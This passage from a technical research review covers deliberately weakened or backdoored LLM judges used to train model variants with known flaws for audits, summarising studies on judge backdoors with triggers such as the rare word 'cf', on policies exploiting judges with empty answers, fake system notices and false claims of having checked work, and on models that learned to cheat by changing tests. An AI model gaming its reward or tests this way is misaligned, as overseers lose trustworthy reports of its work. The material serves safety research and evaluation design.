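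Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them the two models were right on different questions. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers to 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 17% went from wrong to right. The team should therefore also count the verdicts that differ between the weakened and unmodified judges, and compare that count with the number that differ between its two runs of the unmodified judge. If the weakened judge changes fifty verdicts and a second run of the unmodified judge changes only five to eleven, the team should find out why.

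### What clean accuracy can certify

Researchers who study backdoors face a similar problem. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. It must leave the model's other behaviour unchanged, or someone will notice. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, planted backdoors in language models that grade answers from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned the judges on data in which 10% of the examples contained a trigger, and in most settings they also changed those examples' scores. The trigger was a rare word ("cf"), a writing style or a type of sentence structure.

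They then measured attack success and clean accuracy on 80 prompts from MT-Bench. Attack success is how often the judge gives answers containing the trigger the score the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is how often it gives answers without the trigger exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini does. In the clearest case, with the rare word and full control of the training data, the share of top marks rose from 0% to 93.8%, while clean accuracy went from 42.5% to 45.0%.

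Tong and colleagues report that their judges' clean accuracy changed by −2.56 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.83, although the 18 changes in their main results average about −5.5. Individual judges ranged from a gain of 12.5 points to a loss of 22.5. A team trains its policy on one judge, so a small average change across many judges is no evidence that the team's own judge is sound.

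The figure for a single judge is not much better, because 80 prompts are too few. Even if the poisoned judge's scores had not changed on any prompt, the rule of three would allow changes on up to 3.75% of answers, which is more than the maths team's tolerance. Clean accuracy could also miss some changes. The judge already disagreed with GPT-4o-mini on 57.5% of the prompts, and on those it could have moved from slightly wrong to badly wrong without lowering its clean accuracy. Neither measure shows much about how the judge treats good answers that contain the trigger, because nearly all the answers with the trigger were poor, with an average score below 2 from GPT-4o-mini.

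These measurements were enough to show that such an attack is possible, but they would not support an answer key. When Tong and colleagues planted a backdoor in a judge that picks the better of two answers, its accuracy on clean inputs fell from 78.75% to 65.0%, 43.8% or 53.8%, depending on the attacker's access to the data. They describe this as a slight drop. A judge that has lost up to 35 points of accuracy on ordinary answers would be useless to an auditor who expects a model with one known flaw.

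More sophisticated single-number comparisons have the same limitation. EPIC and STARC are methods for measuring the distance between two reward functions. They first remove differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a change of scale, and then reduce the rest to one number. The weakened judge is supposed to differ from the unmodified one, so a distance above zero doesn't indicate a fault. The size of the distance also doesn't show where the judges differ. With the mix of answers assumed earlier, the intended flaw changes about 1.5% of all verdicts. A judge that lacked this flaw but wrongly rejected another 3% of right answers would be about equally far from the unmodified judge.

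### Looking for side effects nobody listed

All of these tests depend on cells that the team thought of in advance. The simplest way to find other side effects is to read every probe outside the intended scope on which the two judges disagree. The suspicious cell has 40 such answers. Whoever reads them should not know which judge gave which verdict, and should write down what the answers have in common before seeing the totals.

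Suppose 27 of the 34 newly rejected answers (79%) state only a result, without any working. This suggests a cause only if such answers are less common among the 346 that both judges accept, so the reader needs to read a sample of those too. If 20% of the sample lack working, the team has a plausible cause. The instruction to trust checked answers may have made the weakened judge more likely to reject answers that show no sign of a check. The team can test this on new problems by giving both judges each right answer with and without its working. The unmodified judge may also prefer answers with working, so the preference counts as a side effect only if it is stronger in the weakened judge.

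This precaution matters for any automated search for biases, because ordinary judges already have many. Fein and colleagues found that their five reward models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of the answers. A search that examined only the weakened judge would find such biases too, and the team might wrongly attribute them to the weakening.

Automated searches seem able to find biases without starting from a list of suspected ones. *BiasScope* (2026) presents one such method and notes that most earlier work only confirmed biases that researchers already suspected. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for features that predict which of two answers is labelled as better. On a standard set of human preferences, it found the known effects of length, formatting and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes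 explanations for a reward model's preferences and filters them by testing them on altered answers. Six candidates remained, including a preference for prestigious language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. The team could adapt such a method to find features that predict when the two judges will disagree.

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, covers inputs that would never appear in a normal probe set. A program makes thousands of altered answers, for example by changing the number format, translating a sentence, deleting the working or leaving the answer empty, and both judges score them all. The team needs no labels at this stage because it's only looking for disagreements between the judges. Lyu and colleagues ran a simple version of this test with nearly empty answers. For the maths judge, the program should also produce near misses of the claim that an answer has been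 checked, such as "I have not checked this" or "please check this result". The weakened judge might accept an answer with either sentence, even though neither sentence makes that claim.

If 1.3% of verdicts change on their own, 10,000 altered answers will produce about 130 disagreements even when the two judges are equally good. The team should look for kinds of alteration that produce many more disagreements than the rest, and check each suspected side effect on new probes.

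### Does narrow fine-tuning spread?

A team that weakens its judge by fine-tuning has particular reason to search widely for side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies, one by Betley and colleagues and one by Khan and colleagues, in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour elsewhere in ways that tests on the task itself did not predict. Neither study weakened a judge, but the results for backdoored judges are consistent with their findings.

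In the main results of Tong and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by an average of about 1 point for the six judges with the rare word, 7 for the six with a style trigger, and 9 for the six with a trigger in the sentence structure. They suggest that learning the structural trigger interfered with what the judge had learned about other sentence structures. The results vary so much within each group that the evidence for this pattern is weak, but the pattern is plausible. The word "cf" rarely appears in ordinary answers, so a judge can learn a rule about it without changing how it judges other answers, whereas a style shares features with many normal answers. A claim to have checked the result is more like a style than a rare word, because people can express it in many ways and it resembles other signs of care. The maths team should therefore expect the error to spread to some similar answers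 and choose its extra cells to test for this, starting with answers that are careful, confident or methodical but don't claim to have checked the result.

### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

Once the team knows why its judge rejects too many right answers, it will probably try to repair the judge, perhaps by adding "Do not mark an answer down for leaving out a check" to the instructions. A repair like this can create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where researchers remove one bias from a reward and training then exploits another.

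In their main experiment, they trained a small Llama model with a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tried three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each. As the penalty grew, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. The runs without a penalty showed neither effect, so the penalty was responsible, not the training in general. Plausibly, a policy penalised for length drops its expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score answers without them higher anyway.

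A comparison of the two judges would not have found this, because the edit did exactly what its code says and nothing more. The change in confidence came from the policy. In the kind of training that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, the best policy for a reward R is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the policy before training and β controls how far training can move away from it. Suppose length and confidence follow a normal distribution in the answers of π₀, with covariance *s*. Subtracting λ times the length from the reward then shifts average confidence by −λ*s*/β. If short answers tend to be more confident, *s* is negative and confidence rises, although no part of the edit mentions confidence. The covariance belongs to the policy's own answers and can be quite different in the probe set.

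Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases that have the same probes, the same true quality scores, and the same reward before and after the edit, but different starting policies. After training, the edit succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with an unwanted shift in another, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, lowering true quality. Any figure calculated from the probes, such as accuracy, agreement or a distance between rewards, is the same in all four cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The theorem is about removing a bias, but adding one changes the reward in a similar way, so the same limit should apply to a weakened judge. For example, if wrong answers with the claim also tend to be long, a policy may learn to write longer answers from a judge that has no preference for length.

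They also show how a test can mislead when it mixes answers to different prompts. Measured this way, a published method for removing length bias seemed to succeed, lowering the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the method left all four of the newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so this is the bias a policy would respond to. The maths team should likewise check its repaired judge by giving both judges several answers to each problem and comparing their rankings.

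A counterpart to the theorem shows that adding answers from policies optimised for each reward, and tracking several features in them, is enough to separate the four cases. Best-of-N selection is an approximation that takes less compute. The policy writes N answers to each problem, and the team keeps the answer the judge scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery. The maths team can run the selection once with the unmodified judge and once with the weakened one, then add the selected answers to its probes. After any repair, it should measure every cell again on new probes, even those that passed before.

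## Checking that the policy will meet the flaw

Even if the maths team repairs its judge and every cell passes, the policy may still learn nothing from the flaw. Training can only reinforce text that the policy produces, so a policy that never claims to have checked its answers can't be rewarded for that claim. The judge must also score answers that make the claim above other answers to the same problem, because training works by comparing them. If either condition fails, the answer key will list a failure that the model variant doesn't have. The team can estimate before training whether both conditions will hold.

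### A common error that training did not amplify

A flaw can appear constantly in training and still have little effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, as the judge. MBPP has only about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, then repeated the training with about 105 automatically generated tests per task as the judge.

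Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the small test suite but failed the large one. This count predicted which tasks would produce false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Faults in the large suite caused some of the apparent false passes, but a review of all 2,821 confirmed that 48% were wrong programs.

However, training did not make false passes more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. After 400 steps, the models trained on the large suite were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks than those trained on the small one (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

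Zhang's explanation is that a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one, so training does not favour it. For training to favour only wrong programs, every passing program in a group must be wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. Even then, the policy had no obvious pattern to learn, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs on the task with the most persistent false passes were different. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is also unlikely to help with another task. The maths team's flaw should be easier to learn because the same sentence works on every problem.

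Some judges have a flaw that works across problems even though nobody planted it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school maths problems with judges that could not see the correct result. One 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of a policy's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training, while the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. The policy gave 64 answers per step and about three quarters were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 13 wrong answers per step from the start. The result probably differs from Zhang's because such a judge responds to how convincing a solution reads, and a convincing style carries over from one problem to the next.

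### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Exposure combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. With *N* answers per training step, the expected number of accepted answers with the pattern is

exposure per step = N × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts)

Lyu and colleagues tested whether this number predicts what a policy will learn, and wrote down their predictions before training. They chose one text for each of the 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer mentioned earlier, such as a lone opening brace or "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." They submitted each text to seven judges as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

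Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never gave such answers by itself, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns, teaching the policy to produce them before the main training. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the chosen texts.

Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three starting policies and rotated these percentages among the patterns, so each pattern had every percentage once. This let them separate the effect of the policy's habits from that of the judge's errors. They then sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure how often it produced each pattern.

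The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Of these, 24 paired each of four judges with each of the three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Another 9 paired three held-out judges with the same policies on hard problems only, and 3 control runs used a policy with no seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that were wrong, contained the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

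Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to which judge was safer. The fine-tuned judge described earlier was more accurate than the model it was made from, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in one of three. The starting policies were the same for both judges, so the difference came from how often each judge accepted the empty answers.

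The 12 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because the runs share three starting policies. Planted texts also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is very unlike normal training data. The researchers therefore added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two seeded patterns. These patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the pattern with the higher exposure was either less common or less often accepted. The table shows one run for each pair.

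| Pair | Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Claim of authority** | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| 1 | Claim of correctness with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | **Opening brace** | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |
| 3 | **Claim of correctness with no working** | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
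| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

Each step had 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. For the opening brace, the exposure is 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69, or about 4.3 accepted answers per step. For "Thought process:", it is 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86, or about 1.5. The pattern in bold is the one the policy exploited first in each run, and in all six runs it was the pattern with the higher exposure.

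Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was close to 280 divided by the exposure. This suggests that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewarded answers, although that number ranged from 234 to 804. For the opening brace, the prediction was step 62, with a 90% window from 33 to 117, and exploitation began at step 40. In all six added runs, exploitation began within the window but earlier than predicted.

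As a check, Lyu and colleagues engineered a judge to accept every answer that lacked a final box. The policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers, an average of two per step. In the main runs, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was similar, at 1.92 per step. That minimum would probably be lower in longer runs, so a team shouldn't treat it as a general threshold.

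### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. On easy problems, even a pattern with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread.

The formula for the advantage explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers to a problem, each accepted answer has an advantage of

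(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

The researchers multiply this by √(7/8) because they use the sample standard deviation of eight answers. Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of answers to easy problems, so the advantage there was only 0.7 to 0.8.

Rejections matter as well. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *a*, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

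(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than the policy's average answer. An empty answer accepted 60% of the time gains when the average is 20% but loses when the average is 65%. In one extra run, the researchers blocked the most successful pattern. The fake system notice then had the highest exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the average answer. The notice did not spread, and the policy exploited another pattern.

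The maths team can use the same formulas to choose its training problems. Suppose 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain a claim that they have been checked, and the judge meets its specification. The policy solves 20% of the hard problems and 75% of the easy ones.

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers with the claim, per 256 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Average acceptance of all answers | 24% | 73% |
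| Average advantage of a wrong answer with the claim | 1.30 | 0.16 |

The claim earns a reward about a third as often on the easy problems, and its average advantage there is about an eighth as large. A team that trained only on easy problems could easily conclude that its policy was resistant to the flaw.

Difficulty may not explain the whole result of Lyu and colleagues, because their hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources. Their evidence also comes from a single small policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, and almost all of it depends on seeded patterns that the researchers already knew about. A team should calculate exposure for every side effect it has found as well as for the intended flaw, because the policy would probably exploit a side effect with a higher exposure first.

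Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In the four added runs with pairs 1 and 2, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of them, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern fills most of the answers, the average acceptance rate rises to that pattern's rate, so only answers that the judge accepts more often can become more common. The maths team could therefore predict the first exploit correctly and still end up with a model variant with a different failure.

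### A bonus for a chosen feature

Wang and colleagues give the fullest demonstration of training on a deliberately weakened judge. They call their environment CHERRL. It adds the bonus described earlier to the score of an ordinary judge:

biased score = clean score + α × b

Qwen3.5-27B gives the clean score, from 0 to 1, using written grading instructions. The same model with a different prompt serves as the detector, which sets *b* to 1 if it finds a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, α, is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, so they can see whether a rising total score comes from better answers or from the bonus.

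The experiments tested four features (particular words, a three-part format, polite phrases and self-praise) on each of two datasets, for eight settings in total. VerInstruct contains general instructions and HealthBench contains medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B. Reward hacking counted as starting at the first step where the average bonus reached about 0.1 and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers.

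| Feature | Dataset | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Polite phrases | VerInstruct | None | Not given |
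| Three-part format | HealthBench | None | Not given |

Some of these dates are imprecise. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result, but for the format on VerInstruct the results ranged from step 301 to step 443. The damage was clear in some cases. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

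The researchers explain the timing by the odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of poor answers contain self-praise, only about 5.6% of good ones do. The researchers measured the ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. Training on the clean score already makes a feature more common if it tends to appear in good answers, but if it tends to appear in poor ones, their lower clean scores cancel part of the bonus.

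Within each dataset, features with higher ratios were exploited earlier. But there are only three features per dataset, and a random order would produce this pattern in both datasets one time in 36. Self-praise was exploited last in both, so something about it other than its ratio could explain the delay. The ratio also isn't very stable. For the format on VerInstruct, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

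Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy failed to exploit the other two features because they were rare in those datasets. They did not test this, and the odds ratio doesn't show whether they are right, because it measures the link between a feature and quality, not how common the feature is. Counting how often each feature appears in the starting policy's answers would test this directly.

The policy must also be able to produce the feature reliably. When the researchers asked the policy for each feature directly, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three features but only 66% of the time for the format. The format also spread more slowly after its onset. The maths team can test this in minutes by asking its policy to claim that it has checked its answers.

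### What was checked about the detector

Wang and colleagues give no error rates for the detector in their appendices, although they validate other parts of the experiment there. Two of them graded answers from 24 sampled training steps, and the clean judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. Five of them also labelled 120 answers for how strongly the feature appeared, and their labels agreed closely. This shows that people can recognise the features consistently, but the researchers don't report comparing the labels with the detector's verdicts.

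The closest thing to a test of the detector is the experiment in which the policy was asked to include each feature, because the detector was used to judge whether the policy had succeeded. It accepted all 300 answers for the particular words, so it probably rarely misses those. It rejected 34% of the answers for the format, but those failures could be the policy's mistakes or the detector's. The experiment provides almost no evidence about false detections, because every answer was supposed to contain the feature.

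When a feature is rare, most detections can be false. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers contain self-praise, and the detector flags 95% of these but also 5% of the other answers. The bonus then goes correctly to 1.9% of all answers and wrongly to 4.9%. About 72% of the bonuses go to answers without self-praise, and the policy may learn whatever those answers have in common. The detector is itself a judge and needs its own probes, including many answers that seem to have the feature but don't. The 120 labelled answers would be a useful start.

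### What to do when exposure is too low

If exposure is only slightly too low, the best option is to train for longer or with more answers per step, because this changes neither the judge nor the starting policy. It may not be enough, since false passes in Zhang's experiment had still not become more common after twice as many steps. If more training isn't enough, the team can seed the behaviour, change the prompts or widen the flaw, but each choice affects how confidently it can say that the judge caused the failure.

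Seeding can be very effective. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the solution into a small program. It can also cheat by changing the problem or the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the same training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat when trained directly, now cheated in 96% of its final test answers. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process, cheating stayed near zero.

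The flawed reward was the same with and without those examples, so the reward was not the whole cause. Seeding may also determine how a model cheats. The seeded 7-billion-parameter model almost always made the test accept anything, which o4-mini had also done in some of its examples. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat without seeding changed the target number instead. Since these are different models, the examples may not explain the whole difference. The maths team should still seed several wordings of the claim, because a model variant shown only one may just repeat it.

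To show that the weakened judge also contributed, the team needs to train the seeded policy on the unmodified judge. If the claims spread with the weakened judge but fade with the unmodified one, the flaw made them spread. The team should also fine-tune an unseeded policy on the same examples without the claims, then train it on the weakened judge. Lyu and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. With the most easily fooled judge, none of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation, but all three matching seeded runs did. The same seeded policies exploited nothing when trained on a judge that almost never accepted the planted texts. The exploitation therefore required both the seeding and the flaw, and an answer key should record both.

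Choosing harder problems doesn't change the policy's starting habits, so the team can still attribute the failure to the judge. The conclusion then applies to training on hard problems, so the team has to measure the judge's errors on those problems. Adding an instruction such as "state how you checked your answer" is riskier because the policy may learn to make such statements only when told to. Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during training and removed the instruction for the test, which nearly eliminated the cheating. They intended this as a defence, but it would defeat the purpose of a model variant that is supposed to show the failure without prompting.

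Widening the flaw keeps the cause in the judge but may change the failure. Accepting every wrong answer that claims to have checked the result, instead of 80% of them, would raise exposure by only a quarter. Accepting 80% of all wrong answers that express confidence would raise it tenfold if such answers are ten times as common as those with the claim. The policy would then probably learn to sound confident, which may not involve claiming to have checked anything. The team would have to rewrite its specification and repeat its measurements on new probes before using the wider flaw in an answer key. In CHERRL, a larger bonus increased the incentive without changing which answers qualified. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the onset for particular words on HealthBench forward from step 133 to step 70. A larger bonus has no effect, however, until the policy produces an answer that qualifies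 for it.

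## Comparing the measured profile with what training produces

The team can use the checks described so far to predict what the policy will learn. To test the prediction, the team trains two policies from the same starting point, one on the weakened judge and one on the unmodified judge. An independent reference scores every output in both runs. In the maths example, the reference is a program that compares each final result with the answer key.

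### A reference that gives no reward

You can't tell from the judge's own scores whether the prediction came true. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. It applies three different assumptions about which of the accepted responses are correct to the same training record, and the policy's correctness changes differently over training under each one.

The reference must also stay out of the reward completely. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed judge with a correct one on every tenth training step, and this removed most of the damage in the runs that would otherwise have stopped improving early. The team also shouldn't use the reference to choose which checkpoint to keep, because they would tend to pick one where the flaw had little effect. They can avoid this by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

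The control run shows what the same training does without the judge's flaw. In an early version of their access-control experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues trained a policy on a judge with 15% random noise, and the policy's true score fell to 0.083. That score overstated the harm from the noise because the training method was itself unstable, and one run on the exact judge fell to 0.401. After the researchers limited the size of each update, lowered the learning rate and sampled more answers per prompt, the policy trained on the same noisy judge scored 0.678. A training failure can also make every weakened judge look harmless. A ready-made training library that they tried returned a model identical to the starting one, with no sign that anything was wrong.

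Their control used an exact judge, so it measures the harm from all of a judge's errors. The maths team wants to measure only the harm added by the weakening, so its control uses the unmodified judge, which makes some errors of its own.

### Seven weakened judges and what they taught

The access-control experiment is the fullest test of whether a judge's measured errors predict the result of training. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A program finds every minimal reason by checking all 124,416 possible requests.

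The true score of an explanation combines precision *P*, the share of the cited features that belong to any minimal reason, with recall *R*, the largest share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers:

true score = 2PR / (P + R)

Explanations lose points for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. The earlier explanation, which cited eight features when three mattered, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true score is 0.55. The judge that ignored unnecessary features, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the sufficiency judge, gave it 1.00.

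Before training, the researchers measured their judges on template texts about 60 requests. Some texts cited a complete minimal reason, half of such a reason, every feature, or only irrelevant features. Others gave just the decision, or the wrong decision. This measurement used one fixed set of access rules. After the first training runs, the researchers repeated it on the rule sets used in training, which let them include the language-model judge.

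They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps on each judge and tested it on 96 cases from four rule sets it had not seen. Its true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Judge | Selection error, fixed rules | Selection error, training rules | Signed gap, training rules | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
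| Sufficiency: ignores unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: leaves precision out of the score | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
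| Noise, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Outdated: one access rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | Not measured | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues sort the results into four patterns. The policies trained on the sufficiency and recall-only judges hacked those judges by padding their explanations. In the sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, while the explanations became slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the hack. The sufficiency judge's final score of 0.940, mentioned earlier, comes from the first run.

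The outcome-only judge gave its policy little to learn from. Nearly every explanation named the right decision and so got full marks, which left no difference in reward on 137 of the 150 steps. The noisy judges weakened the learning signal. The policy still improved with 5% noise, but with 15% or 30% it ended below its starting score. The other three judges did little or no harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly. For example, the outdated judge scored its policies more than 0.3 too low during training, yet they did about as well as the controls.

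The researchers measure damage as the shortfall from the control mean of 0.871. For policies trained with the sufficiency judge, the shortfall averages 0.218. Of this, 0.140 is improvement that the control made and these policies did not, and only 0.078 is a fall below the starting score. The distinction matters for an answer key because an auditor can find padding in a model but not an improvement that never happened. The outcome-only judge had the highest selection error, but it would be a poor choice for making a model variant because its policy ended within measurement error of its starting score.

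The two control runs also differ by 0.067, which is more than the 0.05 that the researchers allowed for a harmless judge. The damage from the sufficiency judge is much larger than this difference. The smaller effects, especially those from a single run, could easily be due to chance.

### What a second implementation changed

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, using Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency judge did some damage in all ten comparisons with a control, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. The trained policies cited more features than their controls every time.

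The size of the damage did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half of the original 0.218. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. Part of the difference may come from how they define damage. The new controls reached only 0.672 to 0.826, so there was less improvement for the other policies to miss.

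Longer preparatory fine-tuning did make a difference. With a weak starting version of Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. With the longer fine-tuning and the same judge, it was 0.087, so a policy may have to be fairly competent before it can exploit a flaw.

The team should therefore use the error profile to predict which habit will spread, and measure the size of the failure on the trained model. Even that measurement can mislead if it is a single average. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on real access rules, the model trained on the sufficiency judge had the highest overall score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which raised its recall to 0.965, and its low precision of 0.702 reduced its score only a little because many of those features happened to matter. The differences in overall score were within the margin of error, but that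 score alone would not have revealed the padding. The team should break down the reference's scores by kind of output, as it does the judge's errors.

All of this evidence comes from explanations of access decisions and from models with about 4 billion parameters. Training on the real access rules gave no useful measure of damage because the task was so easy that even the control had nothing to learn on 85 of 150 steps.

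### Did optimism do more harm than pessimism?

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their first set of runs with a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

The best fit for β is 1.81 for optimistic judges (those with a positive signed gap) and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. By this measure, a ranking error that reaches the policy does 2.3 times as much damage if the judge is optimistic. They explain that an optimistic judge rewards some bad behaviour that the policy can learn to produce, whereas a pessimistic one withholds reward from good behaviour and so mostly wastes training.

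The explanation is plausible, but the first set of runs supports it less well than the ratio suggests. The sufficiency judge and the judge with 15% noise had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did almost the same damage. The ratio depends on the last factor in the formula. The sufficiency judge gave a learning signal on only 55% to 66% of steps, so it did its damage in fewer updates. Without that factor, the same published figures give slopes of about 0.60 for the optimistic judges and 0.76 for the pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. The researchers also fitted the data after these runs had finished. For the second implementation, the fit predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency judge and 0.389 for the outcome-only judge, but the observed values were 0.084 and 0.033.

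The second implementation is better evidence for the asymmetry. With matching settings, the sufficiency judge reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while 15% noise reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only judge reduced it by 0.122. The fitted ratio was 3.2, although its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

These experiments still can't separate the effect of pessimism from that of randomness, because the only pessimistic judges that often misranked explanations were the noisy ones, and all the optimistic judges had systematic errors. Direction does seem to matter when errors are systematic. Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors in both directions in their experiments on sums. When their judge rejected right answers written in a certain format, the policy learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as usual. When the judge accepted wrong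 answers that the policy could learn to produce, training stopped improving early or collapsed.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a conclusion that sounds very different. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks, using unit tests as the judge, and reversed all the test results for a whole group of answers with probability *p*. If *A* is an answer's normal advantage, reversing the results for the whole group changes it to −*A*, so the expected advantage is

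(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With *p* at 30%, training still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but at 40% of its normal strength. The policy's late scores averaged 0.890 without noise. They stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, and were 2.0 points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

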